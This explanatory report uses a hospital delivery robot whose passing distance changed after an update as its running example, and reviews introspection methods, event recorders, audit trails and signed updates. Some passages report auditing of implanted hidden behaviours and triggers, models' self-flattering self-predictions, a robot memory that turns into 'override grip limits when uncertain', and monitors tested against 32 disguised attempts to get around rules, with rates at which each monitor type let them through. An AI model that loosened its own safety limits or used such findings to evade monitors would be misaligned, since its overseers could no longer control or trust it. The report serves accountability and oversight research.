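SAR's hit rate averaged 0.66 over the eight versions, and the introspection adapter's averaged 0.39. SAR described the wrong behaviour in 29% of its responses, and the introspection adapter did so in 59%. Independent raters who checked a sample found a smaller advantage for SAR, with the introspection adapter giving wrong descriptions 1.3 to 1.7 times as often. The comparison also used a model a fifth the size of the one used for the AuditBench results. Shenoy and colleagues found that accuracy on familiar kinds of behaviour rises with model size, from 37.7% at 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% at 14 billion. The introspection adapter might well be more consistent at 70 billion, but its failures on the smaller model are too complete to ignore.

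To test whether SAR merely summarises the fine-tuning data it uses, Kutsyk and Zieliński saved a model at five points while it learned to switch to French. The data were the same throughout, but the hit rate was at most 0.08 while the model had not learned the behaviour or had learned it only weakly. It rose above 0.50 once the model had learned it. This is fairly good evidence that the reports reflect what the model learned, though it comes from one behaviour. Because SAR needs the fine-tuning data, the supplier of the hospital robot's weights could use it, but the hospital probably could not.

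### Changes that nobody planned

In all these experiments, researchers chose a behaviour and trained it into the model. If the new weights caused the hospital robot's close passes, those passes were more likely a side effect of the update.

*Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) examines side effects in 213 models that people had fine-tuned for many different purposes and shared on Hugging Face. The researchers gave each model and its original version the same 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories, from cyberattacks to copyright, and had a language model score how fully each response complied, from 1 to 5. For each category, they subtracted the original model's average score from the fine-tuned model's, so a positive number means that fine-tuning made the model riskier. They then trained adapters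 to describe this change in words.

They also designed a new kind of adapter. A standard one receives the input to each layer and adds its own contribution next to that of the fine-tuning. The new one receives the output of the original weights and the output of the fine-tuned addition as two separate inputs, so it can work directly on what fine-tuning changed. The hardest test used models and categories that were both absent from training. The scores below average accuracy with a measure that gives rare answers the same weight as common ones, over two base models, with three and with five possible answers:

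| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model, asked directly | 14.9 |
| Random guessing | 25.6 |
| Always giving the commonest answer | 33.7 |
| Standard adapter | 35.3 |
| Simple classifier reading the model's internal activity | 36.8 |
| New adapter | 41.3 |

The average somewhat overstates how well the adapters work. When the only question was whether a model had become safer, riskier or neither, the new adapter was right in 56.3% of cases for one base model and 51.9% for the other. Always giving the most common answer would have been right in 48.4% and 51.0%. The standard adapter did worse than this baseline, at 47.0% and 43.6%. Results were better for new models in familiar categories, where the new adapter averaged 52.1, compared with 39.5 for the most common answer. A supplier worried about passing distance would therefore do better to train an adapter on passing distance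 than to rely on a general one to detect it.

Yoshida and colleagues obtained the correct answers by replaying the same requests through the old and new versions. Anyone who still has both versions can measure the change directly in this way, without asking the model. But nobody can replay every situation a robot may meet, so the model's report is useful for suggesting what to measure. A list of guesses with some errors is acceptable for this purpose, as long as people treat the guesses as things to test.

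### Knowledge of itself or of AI in general

A correct report can also be a lucky guess based on what AI systems are usually like. For example, "I now move faster and leave less room" is a sensible answer for any delivery robot asked how an update changed it. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, measured how much of a model's self-description is such guessing. They used ordinary language models, without adapters, and nine behavioural tests. One test recorded, for each school or university subject, how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user pushes back. The models predicted their own rates, and the researchers calculated the correlation between predicted and measured rates, which is 1 for a perfect match in pattern and 0 for none.

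Blandfort and Pawar asked models to predict their own behaviour. The predictions scored +0.04 when the models received only a description of the situation and +0.24 when they saw the exact test questions. When the models saw the same questions but were asked about "capable AI agents in general", their answers predicted their own behaviour at +0.28. Other models' predictions about themselves did better still, at +0.35. The clearest effect of asking a model about itself was a bias in its favour. On behaviours where a high rate is harmful, models predicted a rate 0.15 lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Larger models did not clearly do better.

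This doesn't refute the adapter studies, which train models to describe what fine-tuning changed and often ask about odd habits, such as a fondness for tidal pools, that few people would attribute to AI systems in general. It is much easier to guess that a robot passes closer after an update, so a test on a robot would need the same control. The tester would ask the robot about itself and about delivery robots in general, and give it credit only for the difference between the answers.

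Blandfort and Pawar also tried to train self-knowledge into four models by fine-tuning them on records of their own behaviour. The models learned to predict some of it, but the training also changed their behaviour, so their answers partly described how they had behaved before. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in a narrower setting in *Introspective Coupling*. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as "Hint: A", and trained it to say how its answer would change without the hint. The correct explanations came from the model as it was before training. The loss also penalised changes in the model's answers to the questions themselves.

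The model's answers drifted anyway, and its explanations drifted with them. When the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the trained model gave the one that fitted its new behaviour 79% of the time. The figure was 82% on a task about moral judgements and 63% on one about refusals. Without the penalty, the explanations fitted the old behaviour better. When Guo and colleagues mixed in unrelated training that shifted the model's behaviour further, the explanations changed to match, although nobody had supplied new ones.

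The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different kinds of question. Guo and colleagues asked about one answer and one cue, and the network computes that answer in a single pass. Blandfort and Pawar asked for rates over many situations, and they point out that no single pass contains those rates. For a robot, "Would you have left more room if the delivery had not been urgent?" is the kind of question that worked, while "Do you pass people more closely than you did last week?" is the kind that didn't, because it asks about a habit across many corridors. The supplier would also have to include explanation training from the start, because the explanations in these experiments kept up with changes that happened alongside that training. Guo and colleagues did not test a later update that leaves it out.

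### What the weights cannot reveal

Even if one of these methods worked perfectly on the hospital robot, it could not establish who updated the robot or when. If the supplier installs a file of weights on Monday and an intruder installs an exact copy on another robot on Tuesday, the two networks are identical. Given the same question and the same random choices, they produce the same answer, so the answer cannot depend on who installed the weights, when they did so or whether anyone authorised it. A supplier could train a model to output its version and origin, but the intruder's copy would output the same details, and someone else could train a model to output false ones.

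The answer would also leave out changes people made outside the weights, such as the technician's speed setting and the nurse's "hurry". The language model can repeat "hurry" only if the robot has stored it among the instructions. Even for changes to the weights, the conditions that set off a behaviour are the least trustworthy part of a report. Kutsyk and Zieliński found that both their method and the introspection adapter often name the right behaviour but give a false trigger, such as a user saying hello in Spanish.

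All six studies used language models that answer in text, and none tested a policy that moves a robot. The method would not transfer easily, because many policies output only movements and cannot report in words. If a separate language model writes the reports, an adapter attached to it can draw on changes to that model's weights, but not on changes to the policy's weights. The most promising candidates are the VLAs that already write out reasoning before they move. A researcher could fine-tune a few hundred copies of one to keep different distances from people, then train an adapter to state the distance. The researcher could then attach the adapter to a copy trained on a distance the adapter has never seen, and compare its answer with the measured distance. This would have to be done on a test machine, since an adapter changes the network it joins and could change how the robot moves.

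## Recording what the robot sensed, decided and did

To find out how close the robot came to a nurse at 7:14 one morning, an investigator needs a record made at that time. Neither the robot's later explanation nor a description drawn from its weights can replace it. Larger aircraft began keeping such records in 1958, when flight recorders came into use, and the recorders on modern aircraft store more than 1,000 quantities, as Winfield, van Maris and colleagues note in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (2022).

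### From the flight recorder to the ethical black box

In 2017, Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed fitting robots with an "ethical black box". It would continuously record a robot's sensor readings and internal state, according to Winkle, Jirotka and colleagues' summary in *What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (2020). Investigators could then establish who was responsible for an accident, and the public would have better grounds for trusting robots. Winfield and Jirotka called the recorder "ethical" because they thought it would be irresponsible to deploy a social robot, one designed to interact directly with people, without it.

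*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) describes a more ambitious use, in which the box would store the successive internal states of the software that handles a robot's ethical reasoning. An investigator could then read from them exactly why the robot decided wrongly. This could work for a program that follows written rules, but a VLA's internal states are long lists of unlabelled numbers, so storing them would not by itself explain a close pass.

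In 2022 Winfield and colleagues published a draft open standard for the box, which anyone may use free of charge. It is incomplete, as Winfield acknowledged in Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022), and covers only the data and their format. It defines three types of record:

| Record | Number | Required contents | Optional contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta data | One | Robot's name and manufacturer; name and contact details of a responsible person; recorder's name and version | Robot's version and serial number; operator |
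| Data data | One | Number of stored robot data records; where the next one goes; dates and times of the oldest and newest | Fields the manufacturer defines |
| Robot data | Many, up to a fixed maximum | Time on the robot's own clock | Commanded and actual motor positions; battery level; touch, infrared, line-following, motion and temperature sensors; sound; camera frames; text commands and replies; decision code with a reason; wifi status; fields the manufacturer defines |

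Every record also contains its size, the recorder's own date and time, and a checksum, a number computed from the contents and used to detect accidental damage. When the storage is full, the recorder overwrites the oldest robot data. The draft suggests one record every two seconds for motors and short-range sensors, one every ten seconds for camera images, and one whenever somebody gives a command. Its example of a data data record lists 400 stored records, which cover just over 13 minutes at one every two seconds. A recorder that small would have overwritten the morning's passes long before a nurse complained at lunch.

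The draft illustrates robot data with a record from a small two-wheeled robot:

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| recS | 017:00000nnn | 17 fields, and the number of characters |
| ebbD | 2022:04:20 | Date |
| ebbT | 16:40:20:000 | Time on the recorder's clock |
| batL | 255 | Battery level |
| actV | 001:-175.54 | Angle of the left wheel |
| actV | 002:102.09 | Angle of the right wheel |
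| irSe (eight fields) | 0.23 for sensor 6, 0.15 for sensor 7, 0.05 for the others | Infrared readings |
| decC | 0020:obstacle detected | Turning left to avoid an obstacle on the right |
| wifi | 1:255 | Connected, good signal |
| chkS | CFA3569A | Checksum |

The raised readings on sensors 6 and 7 fit the stated reason, so an investigator can partly check the decision against the sensor data, though the stated reason may not be what actually led to the decision. The example also omits the time on the robot's own clock, which the draft requires. This is probably an oversight, but the two clocks can disagree, and an investigator has to know by how much to tell whether a close pass came before or after an overnight change.

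The draft's meta data give little help in detecting updates. The robot's version number is optional, no field names the version of a model, and each recorder holds only one meta data record. If somebody updates the robot and rewrites that record, the recorder no longer shows which version produced the older robot data. A manufacturer could fix this by recording the version in every robot data record, in a field it defines itself.

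Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot affect how the robot behaves. Winfield and colleagues also hope that robots will use the recorder to answer "Why did you just do that?", but they concede in a footnote that this would break the one-way rule. A finished standard, IEEE 7001 (2021), sets graded levels of transparency for different groups, including users and accident investigators, but does not prescribe a record format like this one.

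### What staged accidents taught

RoboTIPS, the research project behind the draft, tested the recorder by staging accidents and asking investigators who did not know the script to explain them. *A Draft Open Standard for an Ethical Black Box* (Winfield, 2022) describes the first scenario, in which a neighbour finds an elderly person on the kitchen floor and a care robot wandering about that has not called for help. The investigators inspected the scene, read the log and questioned witnesses, who were not always reliable. In the April 2022 pilot they correctly identified the robot's part in the accident, and according to RoboTIPS (2025) a different pair did so in the full staging that July.

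The project's second scenario, in June 2023, comes closest to the hospital case. A robotic dog distressed a girl who had become attached to it, partly because a software virus had changed its behaviour. The virus counts as an update here because it changed the robot from outside, although nobody authorised it. The investigators identified the cause of the misbehaviour from the testimony and the log. RoboTIPS does not report which log entries pointed to the virus. That would have been the most useful detail for anyone designing a log to reveal updates.

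*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) gives a fuller account of the third staging. A warehouse worker, Paul, wore a powered exoskeleton that helped him lift boxes. After a scuffle in which a colleague fell, Paul went back to work alone, and a box fell on his face when the exoskeleton stopped responding. The recorder stored 12 values once a second. Six covered the electrical signals sensed from his muscles and the decisions based on them, and six covered the position, torque and temperature of the elbows.

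The investigators explained Paul's own accident with high confidence. Every value in the log went to zero at the moment he fell, which they took as proof of a power failure, and the organisers had indeed planned to cut the power. The investigators had low confidence in their explanation of the scuffle. The log showed no arm movement at the time, which suggested that Paul had not pushed his colleague, but a fault had kept the muscle data out of the log that day. The samples were also a second apart, so the log could have missed a quick shove.

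Winfield and colleagues call the zeros clear and unambiguous evidence, yet they later report that a row of zeros could equally mean that the recorder had failed. They therefore recommend a "heartbeat", a regular entry which means only that the robot is on and working. The investigators had trouble interpreting the raw numbers and asked for software that could plot or replay them. They also wished they had read the log before the interviews, so that they could have asked more precise questions. However, they warned that people can find a log too convincing, since it covers only part of what happened.

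These exercises are good at exposing practical faults in a recorder, but they are weaker evidence that the recorder makes investigations more accurate, because no second team investigated the same accident without the log. Some investigators were also colleagues of the researchers. Carl Macrae, who led the exoskeleton investigation, had co-written the 2020 plan for the staged accidents.

### What a robot run by a VLA has to log

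The draft's decision codes suit a robot that chooses from a list such as stop, turn left and turn right. A VLA has no such list, and it often puts out a short sequence of movements at a time. An investigator who wants to reconstruct one of these movements needs everything that went into it, and has to be able to separate the policy's output from later corrections. For a close pass by the hospital robot, the additional entries might look like this:

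| Entry | Invented example | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Model identifier | Hash of the weights file | Tells which weights produced the movement |
| Full instruction and context | "Take the samples to the laboratory. Hurry.", with standing instructions, stored preferences and images | Tells whether the nurse's word reached the policy |
| Random seed | 48213 | Lets a replay repeat the same random choices |
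| Proposed action | Path that passes at 0.4 m | Isolates the policy's contribution |
| Action after the safety controller | Same path; minimum distance set to 0.3 m | Tells whether the controller intervened |
| Who was in control | Robot | Rules out a supervisor or a remote operator |

If a robot has separate networks for talking and moving, the log has to contain both the instruction a person gave and the instruction the language model passed on. For example, a nurse may say "hurry" and the language model may send "deliver within four minutes" to the movement network. If the policy runs on a company's server, the robot should also store the model identifier that the server returns with each answer.

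The seed is the number from which the software generates its random choices. With the same weights, inputs and seed, a replay should produce the same movement, apart from small rounding differences between processors. If the seed is missing, an investigator can still run the policy a thousand times on the same inputs and count how often the robot passes at 0.4 m, but cannot reproduce the pass that the nurse complained about.

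*Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (Temel, 2026) describes TRACE, a framework that also logs the alternatives a robot rejected and the conditions under which it would have chosen them. In one simulated decision, a warehouse robot stops for a worker 1.5 m away. The log gives the reason as a collision risk of 0.70 and shows that the robot would have slowed down instead of stopping if the worker had been at least 2 m away. An entry like this would give a hospital much of the information it wants about passing distances.

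Temel reports that 98.1% of 500 simulated decisions could be fully reconstructed, although the 23 incomplete records he mentions would make it 95.4%. The figure mostly reflects failure rates that he programmed into the simulation. A decision also counts as reconstructable if the log contains an action, alternatives and a reason, even if that wasn't the real reason. A VLA that produces a single movement has no rejected alternatives to log, whereas the arm that Wu and colleagues built would have nine, because it picks one of ten candidates.

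### Continuous recording and recording after a trigger

Cars use two kinds of recorder, each with its own rule for what to keep. The UN working group responsible for both wants data that can establish the cause of a crash and the status of the driving system and the driver, according to *IWG on EDRs/DSSAD* (Doherty, 2021). *I can do anything with my AV data* (Pattinson, Ten Holter and colleagues, 2024) compares the two devices. The event data recorder, or crash recorder, keeps measurements such as speed, throttle, braking activity and steering from just before and during a crash. It stores them only if the car's speed changes by more than 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds, an airbag or similar restraint fires, or a device that protects pedestrians, such as a pop-up bonnet, activates.

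The data storage system for automated driving runs all the time. It records when somebody switches automated driving on or off, when the system asks the driver to take over, when the driver overrides it by braking or steering, and when it performs an emergency manoeuvre or fails severely. Pattinson and colleagues call this continuous recording, but the items on the list are events, so the device mainly shows who was driving at a given time rather than everything that happened on the journey. A robot's log needs a similar record of when its supervisors and remote operators were in control.

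Neither device would have recorded the hospital robot's close passes, because nobody took over and nothing collided. The crash recorder's speed trigger would not work on such a robot even in a collision. It requires a speed change of at least 8 km/h, and a robot moving at a brisk walking pace of 1.5 m/s would lose only 5.4 km/h if it hit a wall and stopped.

The distance itself would be a better trigger. ITU's *Automated driving safety data protocol* (2022), a technical report from the UN's telecommunications agency, specifies data that software can use to detect near misses. Possible measures include safe minimum distances to the side and ahead, but the report leaves the thresholds to later standards. With a threshold of 0.5 m, the hospital robot would have stored every 0.4 m pass from the first morning.

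The recorder would still miss a gradual change. If the robot passed people one centimetre closer each day, it would take 50 days to go from 1 m to 0.5 m, and the recorder would store nothing on any of those days. Once it did start storing, the hospital would have records of close passes but no ordinary ones to compare them with. Twelve close passes in 100 encounters is a much higher rate than twelve in 10,000, and only a continuous record shows the total number of encounters. It also shows the robot's normal passing distance before the change, which nobody can record afterwards.

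### How much data the robot would have to keep

Continuous recording runs into a simple limit. A colour image of 640 by 480 pixels, with three bytes per pixel, takes up 921,600 bytes. Three cameras at 30 frames a second produce

3 × 30 × 921,600 ≈ 83 million bytes a second,

which is 83 MB a second, or about 300 GB an hour. Over a twelve-hour day, one robot would fill 3.6 terabytes.

Joint data take up much less space than video. Suppose a robot has 20 motors and records the position, speed and torque of each 100 times a second, with four bytes per value. It would produce 24,000 bytes a second, or 86 MB an hour, about 1/3,500 of the video. TRACE's decision records are of a similar size. Temel estimates 2–5 KB for each of ten decisions a second, or 70–175 MB an hour. To save storage, it therefore makes sense to cut back on images rather than on motor commands or decisions.

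Ordinary video compression could reduce 300 GB to a few gigabytes by discarding detail that people hardly notice. A neural network may be sensitive to this detail, so replaying the policy on compressed video could produce a different movement from the one the robot made in the corridor. It is better to keep the exact images that the policy received. If the software shrinks each image to 224 by 224 pixels and runs the policy five times a second, storing the images from three cameras without loss takes about 8 GB an hour. An investigator can then replay the policy faithfully, but may not be able to see whether the nurse stepped sideways between two images.

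Recording selectively can save far more space. Under the ITU specification, the vehicle stores no images, only a list of what it perceived: each object's type, position and speed, and the system's confidence. Such a list inherits any errors in perception. It omits anyone the robot failed to notice, and its distances are wrong if the camera mount has shifted. Even a few raw images would help expose these errors, but the draft standard's one frame every ten seconds is too few. At 1 m/s, the robot travels 10 m between frames and would probably miss a passing nurse.

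### What people expect a machine to remember, and to forget

A thought experiment known as the Molly problem asks what a driverless car ought to remember. A young girl called Molly is crossing the road alone when a self-driving car with nobody in it hits her, and there are no witnesses. ITU's *Automated driving safety data protocol* (2021), a companion report on ethics and law, explains that the scenario deliberately gives few details, so that respondents think about the many ways in which it could have happened. Balcombe (2022), who chaired the ITU group, presented the survey's results:

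| The car's software should be able to recall | Share who expect it |
|---|---|
| Time and location of the collision | 99% each |
| Speed at the collision | 98% |
| When it identified the risk | 93% |
| Whether it detected Molly | 96% |
| Whether it detected her as a human | 91% |
| What it did to avoid her | 96% |
| The same kinds of facts for near misses | 88% |

The survey also found that 73% would prohibit driving by software that lacks this ability. Balcombe's slides do not give the number of respondents, and ITU's *The Molly Problem at a glance* invited anyone to take the survey online, so people with an interest in the subject may have been overrepresented. Even so, figures this high leave little doubt that most people want driving software to have this ability.

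Today's crash recorders fall well short of these expectations. The UN regulation that governs them, as published on EUR-Lex, leaves out location, date and time. A collision with a child may not slow the car enough to set off the speed trigger. If a car of 1,500 kg hits a child of 30 kg at 50 km/h, the impact slows it by only about 1 km/h. Recording whether the car detected Molly is also difficult, because if it did not, only raw sensor data can show that she was there.

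The near-miss figure matters most for the hospital, since a pass at 0.4 m harms nobody. Pattinson and colleagues surveyed 317 people in the UK and found that 84% thought the driver or operator should receive all data about a near miss, but only 50% would give the data to everyone involved. If those views applied here, the hospital would see the log of a close pass, but people would be evenly split on whether the nurse should see it too.

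In the same survey, respondents largely accepted cameras that film the road, but 79% opposed recording conversations in the car and 56% opposed video of the interior. A hospital robot works entirely indoors, among people who are ill, partly undressed or discussing a diagnosis, most of whom did not choose to be near it. A care robot at home is even more intrusive. Winkle and colleagues expected investigators of their staged accident in a flat to need robot video, voice recordings and data from sensors around the home. People probably object to recordings like these more than surveys about cars suggest.

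Privacy therefore limits what a deployer can keep and for how long, even if storage costs nothing. Most of the proposed remedies make the log less useful. Keeping lists of perceived objects instead of images protects patients but makes perception errors hard to find. Blurring faces preserves most of the scene, but the stored images then differ from those the policy received, so a replay may not match the original run. A transcript of commands can replace the sound recording with little loss, as long as it includes the nurse's "hurry". Restricting who may use the data, and for what, does not make the data less useful to an investigator. Pattinson and colleagues' respondents seem to care about such restrictions: 85% would limit manufacturers to anonymised personal data for improving the vehicles, while 34% would let them have everything for that purpose.

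Temel's tiered storage, which he proposes to save space, would also help with privacy. A robot keeps everything for 24 hours. After that, it keeps complete records only of decisions that a person or software has flagged, and summaries of the rest. The risk is that nobody notices a change within the first day, so the contents of the summaries are crucial. For each encounter, the hospital robot could record the time, the smallest distance, its speed, the model identifier and who was in control. At 100 bytes per encounter and 500 encounters a day, these summaries would take up 18 MB a year. They would contain no faces or voices, but would reveal even a drift in distance of a centimetre a day.

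### The 0.4 m passes in the log

The draft standard's interval of two seconds could hide the close passes altogether. Suppose the robot moves at 1 m/s past a nurse who is standing still, and comes within 0.4 m of her. The nearest record may fall a full second before or after that moment, when the robot is 1 m further along the corridor. The distance in the log would then be

√(0.4² + 1²) ≈ 1.08 m,

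which looks like the robot's old habit. With ten records a second, the error would be less than a centimetre.

An investigator can separate the three explanations that the safety controller left open by comparing log entries from the days before and after the night of the changes, provided the log samples fast enough and includes the VLA entries. If the policy used to propose passes at 1 m and now proposes 0.4 m, and the controller left both distances unchanged, the old distance came from the policy. If the policy proposed 0.4 m all along and the controller used to correct it to 1 m, somebody has lowered the limit or disabled the controller. If the log shows 1 m throughout but staff see 0.4 m, the robot is measuring wrongly, and the investigator should check the raw images and the camera mount.

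The log can also help narrow down which of that night's three changes led to the close passes. The instruction field shows which deliveries included "hurry". If the robot passed just as closely on deliveries without it, the nurse's word was not necessary for the close passes. The new weights and the higher speed setting are harder to separate, because both were in place for every delivery that morning. The model identifier would differ from the previous day's, showing that the robot was running different weights, but not who sent them or on whose authority.

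## Recording what was changed, when and by whom

An investigator needs the update record to find out who sent the hospital robot's new weights, who approved them and what else was changed that night. No single organisation can write all of it. 陈, 原 and 李 (2026), in *汉坤具身智能数据合规与治理系列（五）*, a guide from the Chinese law firm Han Kun, point out that one robot is usually supplied by a manufacturer, a model company, a cloud platform and chip and sensor makers, and that an integrator or dealer then brings it to the customer. A model update, a third-party interface or the customer's own settings can undo earlier safety checks. 陈, 原 and 李 want companies to establish who can update or stop the robot remotely, and who holds the evidence needed to reconstruct its actions.

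### From the supplier's build to the first delivery

The new weights went through six steps on their way from the supplier's computers to the hospital corridor. Each step should leave its own entry:

| Step | Who acts | What the update record should contain |
|---|---|---|
| Build | Supplier's engineers | Hash of the new file; version it started from; fine-tuning data and training settings; test results |
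| Approval | A named person at the supplier, and one at the hospital | Who approved it, on what evidence, for which robots and on what conditions |
| Signature | Holder of the supplier's signing key | Which hash and which key; time |
| Staged release | Supplier's release team | Which robots got the file and when; results from the early ones |
| Installation | Update software on the robot | Robot's serial number; old and new hashes; time; success or failure |
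| First use | Robot's control software | Time of the first movement under the new weights; all other versions and settings in force |

The hospital's approval is probably the entry most often missing. If the hospital accepted automatic updates when it signed the contract, nobody there approved the update that night, and the record should cite the contract instead of naming a person who knew nothing about it. In a staged release, the supplier sends the new version to a few robots first and to the rest only if those do well. The record should include what the supplier measured on the early robots. If it measured only delivery times, closer passes could have looked like an improvement.

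Installation and first use can be hours apart. Suppose the robot installs the new weights at 02:04 but keeps using the old ones until it restarts at 06:40. The new weights cannot have caused a close pass at 06:15, even though it came after the installation. The technician's speed setting may have taken effect at the same restart, so the first-use entry has to list the other settings too.

### Linking changes to the people who approved them

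*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a common format that covers most of these steps. Software attached to ordinary development tools records the technical events automatically. For example, FineTuneStart and Evaluation events record how a supplier trained and tested a model. DeploymentCompleted records that the model went into service, and ServingConfigChanged records that somebody changed the instructions or settings around it. Other events, such as DriftDetected and IncidentOpened, record what happens while the model is in service.

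People write the entries about decisions. An Approval authorises something, such as a dataset or a release. A RiskWaiver allows a departure from the usual controls for a limited time or purpose. An Attestation is a person's statement, such as that testing is complete, and is different from the signed hardware report of the same name. Each entry names the person who decided, the reasons, the models and installations concerned, any conditions and the supporting documents.

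Shared identifiers hold the trail together. Every event about the same model, dataset or installation carries the same identifier, so a search for one robot brings up its tests, approvals and settings in order of time. Each entry also contains a hash of the previous one, which makes later alterations detectable. With the fields that Ojewale and colleagues propose for every event, the installation of the hospital robot's new weights could look like this:

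| Field | Invented value |
|---|---|
| event_id | 0412 |
| timestamp | 02:04:10, with date and time zone |
| system | Delivery robot 3, movement policy |
| actor | Supplier's update service |
| event_type | DeploymentCompleted |
| model_id | delivery-policy-5.2 |
| dataset_id | corridor-runs-14 |
| deployment_id | hospital-robot-3 |
| details | Replaces delivery-policy-5.1; hash of new file 7c1e…; old file kept for rollback; supplier's approval in event 0397; hospital's consent in contract, clause 8; purpose: shorter delivery times; takes effect at next restart |
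| prev_hash | a41b… |
| curr_hash | e09d… |
| sig | Supplier's digital signature |

Whenever the policy produces a movement, the data recorder stores the hash of the new file as the model identifier. This entry contains the same hash, so the two records can be matched. Event 0397 would record the manager who allowed the release and the test results she relied on. The technician's change needs a separate entry, a ServingConfigChanged event with the old speed, the new speed and his login.

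An industry could add stricter rules to the format. Ojewale and colleagues give the example of requiring an Approval that covers the installation before any DeploymentCompleted. As a compromise, they suggest that suppliers who will not share their training records could publish a signed reference to an entry, with version identifiers and hashes. The hospital could then confirm that the entry exists and belongs to the installed file without reading the confidential parts. This would reveal a swapped file, but an investigator would still need the supplier's cooperation to learn what the fine-tuning recordings contained.

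The design is a proof of concept so far. Ojewale and colleagues wrote a small Python library that produces such a log, and illustrated it with invented cases, including a medical assistant whose draft notes may have contributed to delayed follow-up care. They leave to later research whether auditors work better with the log. They also acknowledge that it establishes the order of events but not that one caused another.

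### Signed updates and approval numbers in cars

A careful record of updates is of limited use if the robot also accepts files that are missing from it. Carmakers have the same problem, because a modern car contains dozens of small computers with software from different suppliers. Researchers at New York University, the University of Michigan and the Southwest Research Institute developed Uptane, an open design for updating these computers. It divides the authority to update between two servers. One, the image repository, lists every released file with its hash, and the keys that sign this list stay offline. The other, the director, selects which of those files a particular car should install and signs that instruction with keys kept online. The car's main computer installs a file only if the details from both servers match.

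An intruder who takes over the director can therefore send a car the wrong genuine file, but not a forged one. Expiry dates and version numbers in the signed lists make it hard to pass off an old release as the newest. The car's computers sign reports of which files they installed, and the director keeps these reports as an inventory.

If the hospital robot used such a system, a valid signature would prove that someone with the supplier's key released exactly this file, and the director's instruction would prove that the file was meant for this robot. The robot's report would be good evidence that it installed the file, but not proof, because a compromised computer can sign a false report. None of this would establish that the hospital agreed to the update or that the robot keeps a safe distance with the new weights.

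Vehicle approval uses a different identifier. Under UN Regulation No. 156, a carmaker can give the software behind an approved function a software identification number, or RXSWIN, where X is the number of the relevant regulation. Regulation No. 79 covers steering, so steering software has the number R79SWIN. An inspector can read it from the car, and the manufacturer keeps a register of the software versions behind it. The number changes only when an update affects what the authority approved. If R79SWIN is unchanged, the manufacturer is vouching that the steering software still matches its approval, but somebody may well have changed that software.

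Weights are harder to sort by function than ordinary code because the same weights control how a robot turns, slows down and passes people. If a hospital robot's approved passing distance had a number of this kind, the supplier would have to treat every new set of weights as relevant to that distance, or test whether it is.

### Bills of materials for software and models

A software bill of materials records what went into a version of a program, which a version number does not. It lists each component with its supplier, its version and the other components it depends on. When somebody discovers a flaw in a widely used component, a company can search these lists for affected products instead of examining each product. A bill of materials for a model also lists the base model, the datasets and details of the training. The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, both have fields for this information.

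An investigator would mostly compare two such lists. Suppose yesterday's list for the hospital robot's policy names a base model, an image-processing component and a set of recordings called corridor-runs-13, and today's differs only in naming corridor-runs-14. The investigator would then ask about the new recordings and have less reason to suspect the image processing. But two models with identical lists can behave differently, because training also depends on chance and on settings that the list may omit. The list also describes the file as the supplier delivered it, so it cannot include changes that people made to the robot later.

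### Changes that leave the version number as it was

The technician's speed setting and the nurse's "hurry" are changes of this later kind. Ojewale and colleagues want organisations to treat prompts, safety rules and the sources that a model consults as versioned assets, so that every edit has an author and a time. This works only if people make their edits through software that writes to the trail. A service screen that saves a new top speed straight to the robot leaves no entry. At each start, the robot could compute a hash of all its settings and standing instructions and compare it with the last recorded hash. A mismatch would reveal an unrecorded change, though not who made it.

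Memories need closer attention, because a harmless note can become a general rule. *Governable Individuals* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for controlling robots that keep learning in service, gives the example of a robot noting that a glass shelf flexes and that it should grip lower. If the robot later generalises this into "override grip limits when uncertain", it has loosened a safety limit without new software. The record must also include deletions, because deleting a bad rule would otherwise remove the evidence that it existed.

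Some robots also write new skills for themselves. Qin and colleagues describe ASPIRE, an NVIDIA system that writes skills as programs, based on its own attempts, and keeps those that pass testing. Its success on unfamiliar long tasks rose from 4% to 31% with no human involved, but the published system has no signed record of the skills it acquired. Like the notes in a robot's own memory, a skill the robot writes for itself is not an update, but it becomes one for a second robot if the company copies it there. The record should include both self-written and copied skills, since either could explain a change in behaviour.

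The hardest change to detect happens on the model provider's server. Providers retire and replace the models they serve on their own schedules, as Qin and colleagues observe, so the network behind a stable name can change without anyone breaking a promise. They know of no documented incident of this kind in robotics, but that is only mildly reassuring, because such a replacement leaves few traces for a robot's owner to find.

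Some providers offer fixed, dated versions of their models alongside general names that they redirect to newer ones. A hospital can reduce the risk by requiring a dated version in its contract, along with advance notice before the provider withdraws it. The model identifier returned with each answer helps only if the provider reports it honestly. Repeating the same test questions every day would expose some replacements, but not all, since Qin and colleagues found two models from different providers that gave identical answers to all their questions.

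### An identity based on authority

Qin and colleagues argue that neither a version number nor a hash of the weights can identify a robot that keeps learning, because both are out of date after the first change in the field. They instead tie identity to a formal statement of the robot's authority, which they call a boundary contract. The contract sets out what the robot is for, what it may not do, which capabilities, memory structure and bodies it may have, who may update it, and how others can audit it. The contract is fixed when the robot enters service, and its hash, called the identity digest, becomes the robot's public identity.

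The robot needs no permission to learn or to gain memories and skills within the contract. The system adds these changes to a signed log, and the digest stays the same. Anything that would widen the contract, such as new authority, a new body or a new model supplier, requires a transaction called MODIFY. The operator has to sign this transaction, which changes the digest on a public record. The robot therefore cannot extend its own authority, however capable it becomes.

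A monitor outside the neural network enforces the contract. It intercepts every action the robot proposes and judges it by what it would read, write, change or spend. Qin and colleagues tested several monitors in software against 32 disguised attempts to get around the rules. One that checked only the names of actions let 75% through, two that checked text and file paths let through 50% and 25%, and one that traced what each action touched let none through. The last result is impressive, but it covers one fixed set of attempts in a restricted environment, and they acknowledge that nobody knows how to build a reliable monitor for unrestricted actions. The result is also poor evidence about movement, because an action such as passing a nurse at 0.4 m doesn't read or write files.

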